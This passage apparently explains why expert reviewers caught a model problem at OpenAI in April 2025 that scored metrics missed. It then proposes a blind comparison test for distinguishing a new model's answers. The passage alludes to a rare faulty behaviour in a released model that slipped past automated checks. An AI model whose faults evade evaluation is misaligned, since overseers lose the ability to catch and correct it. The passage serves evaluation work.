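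Expert reviewers aren't limited to a list of bins, and in April 2025 they were the only part of OpenAI's process that pointed towards the problem. But they read slowly, and a reviewer who reads 200 answers will probably miss a fault that occurs in one answer in a thousand. Their impressions also come without an error rate, which makes them easy to overrule when the numbers look good.

A blind comparison can partly fix this. The team first lets a reviewer study labelled answers from both models. It then shows the reviewer new pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from each model, and asks which answer is the new model's. If the models were identical, the reviewer would guess 15 or more out of 20 correctly only about 2% of the time. The reviewer can then explain how they recognised the new model, and the team can add a bin for that feature to its next check.
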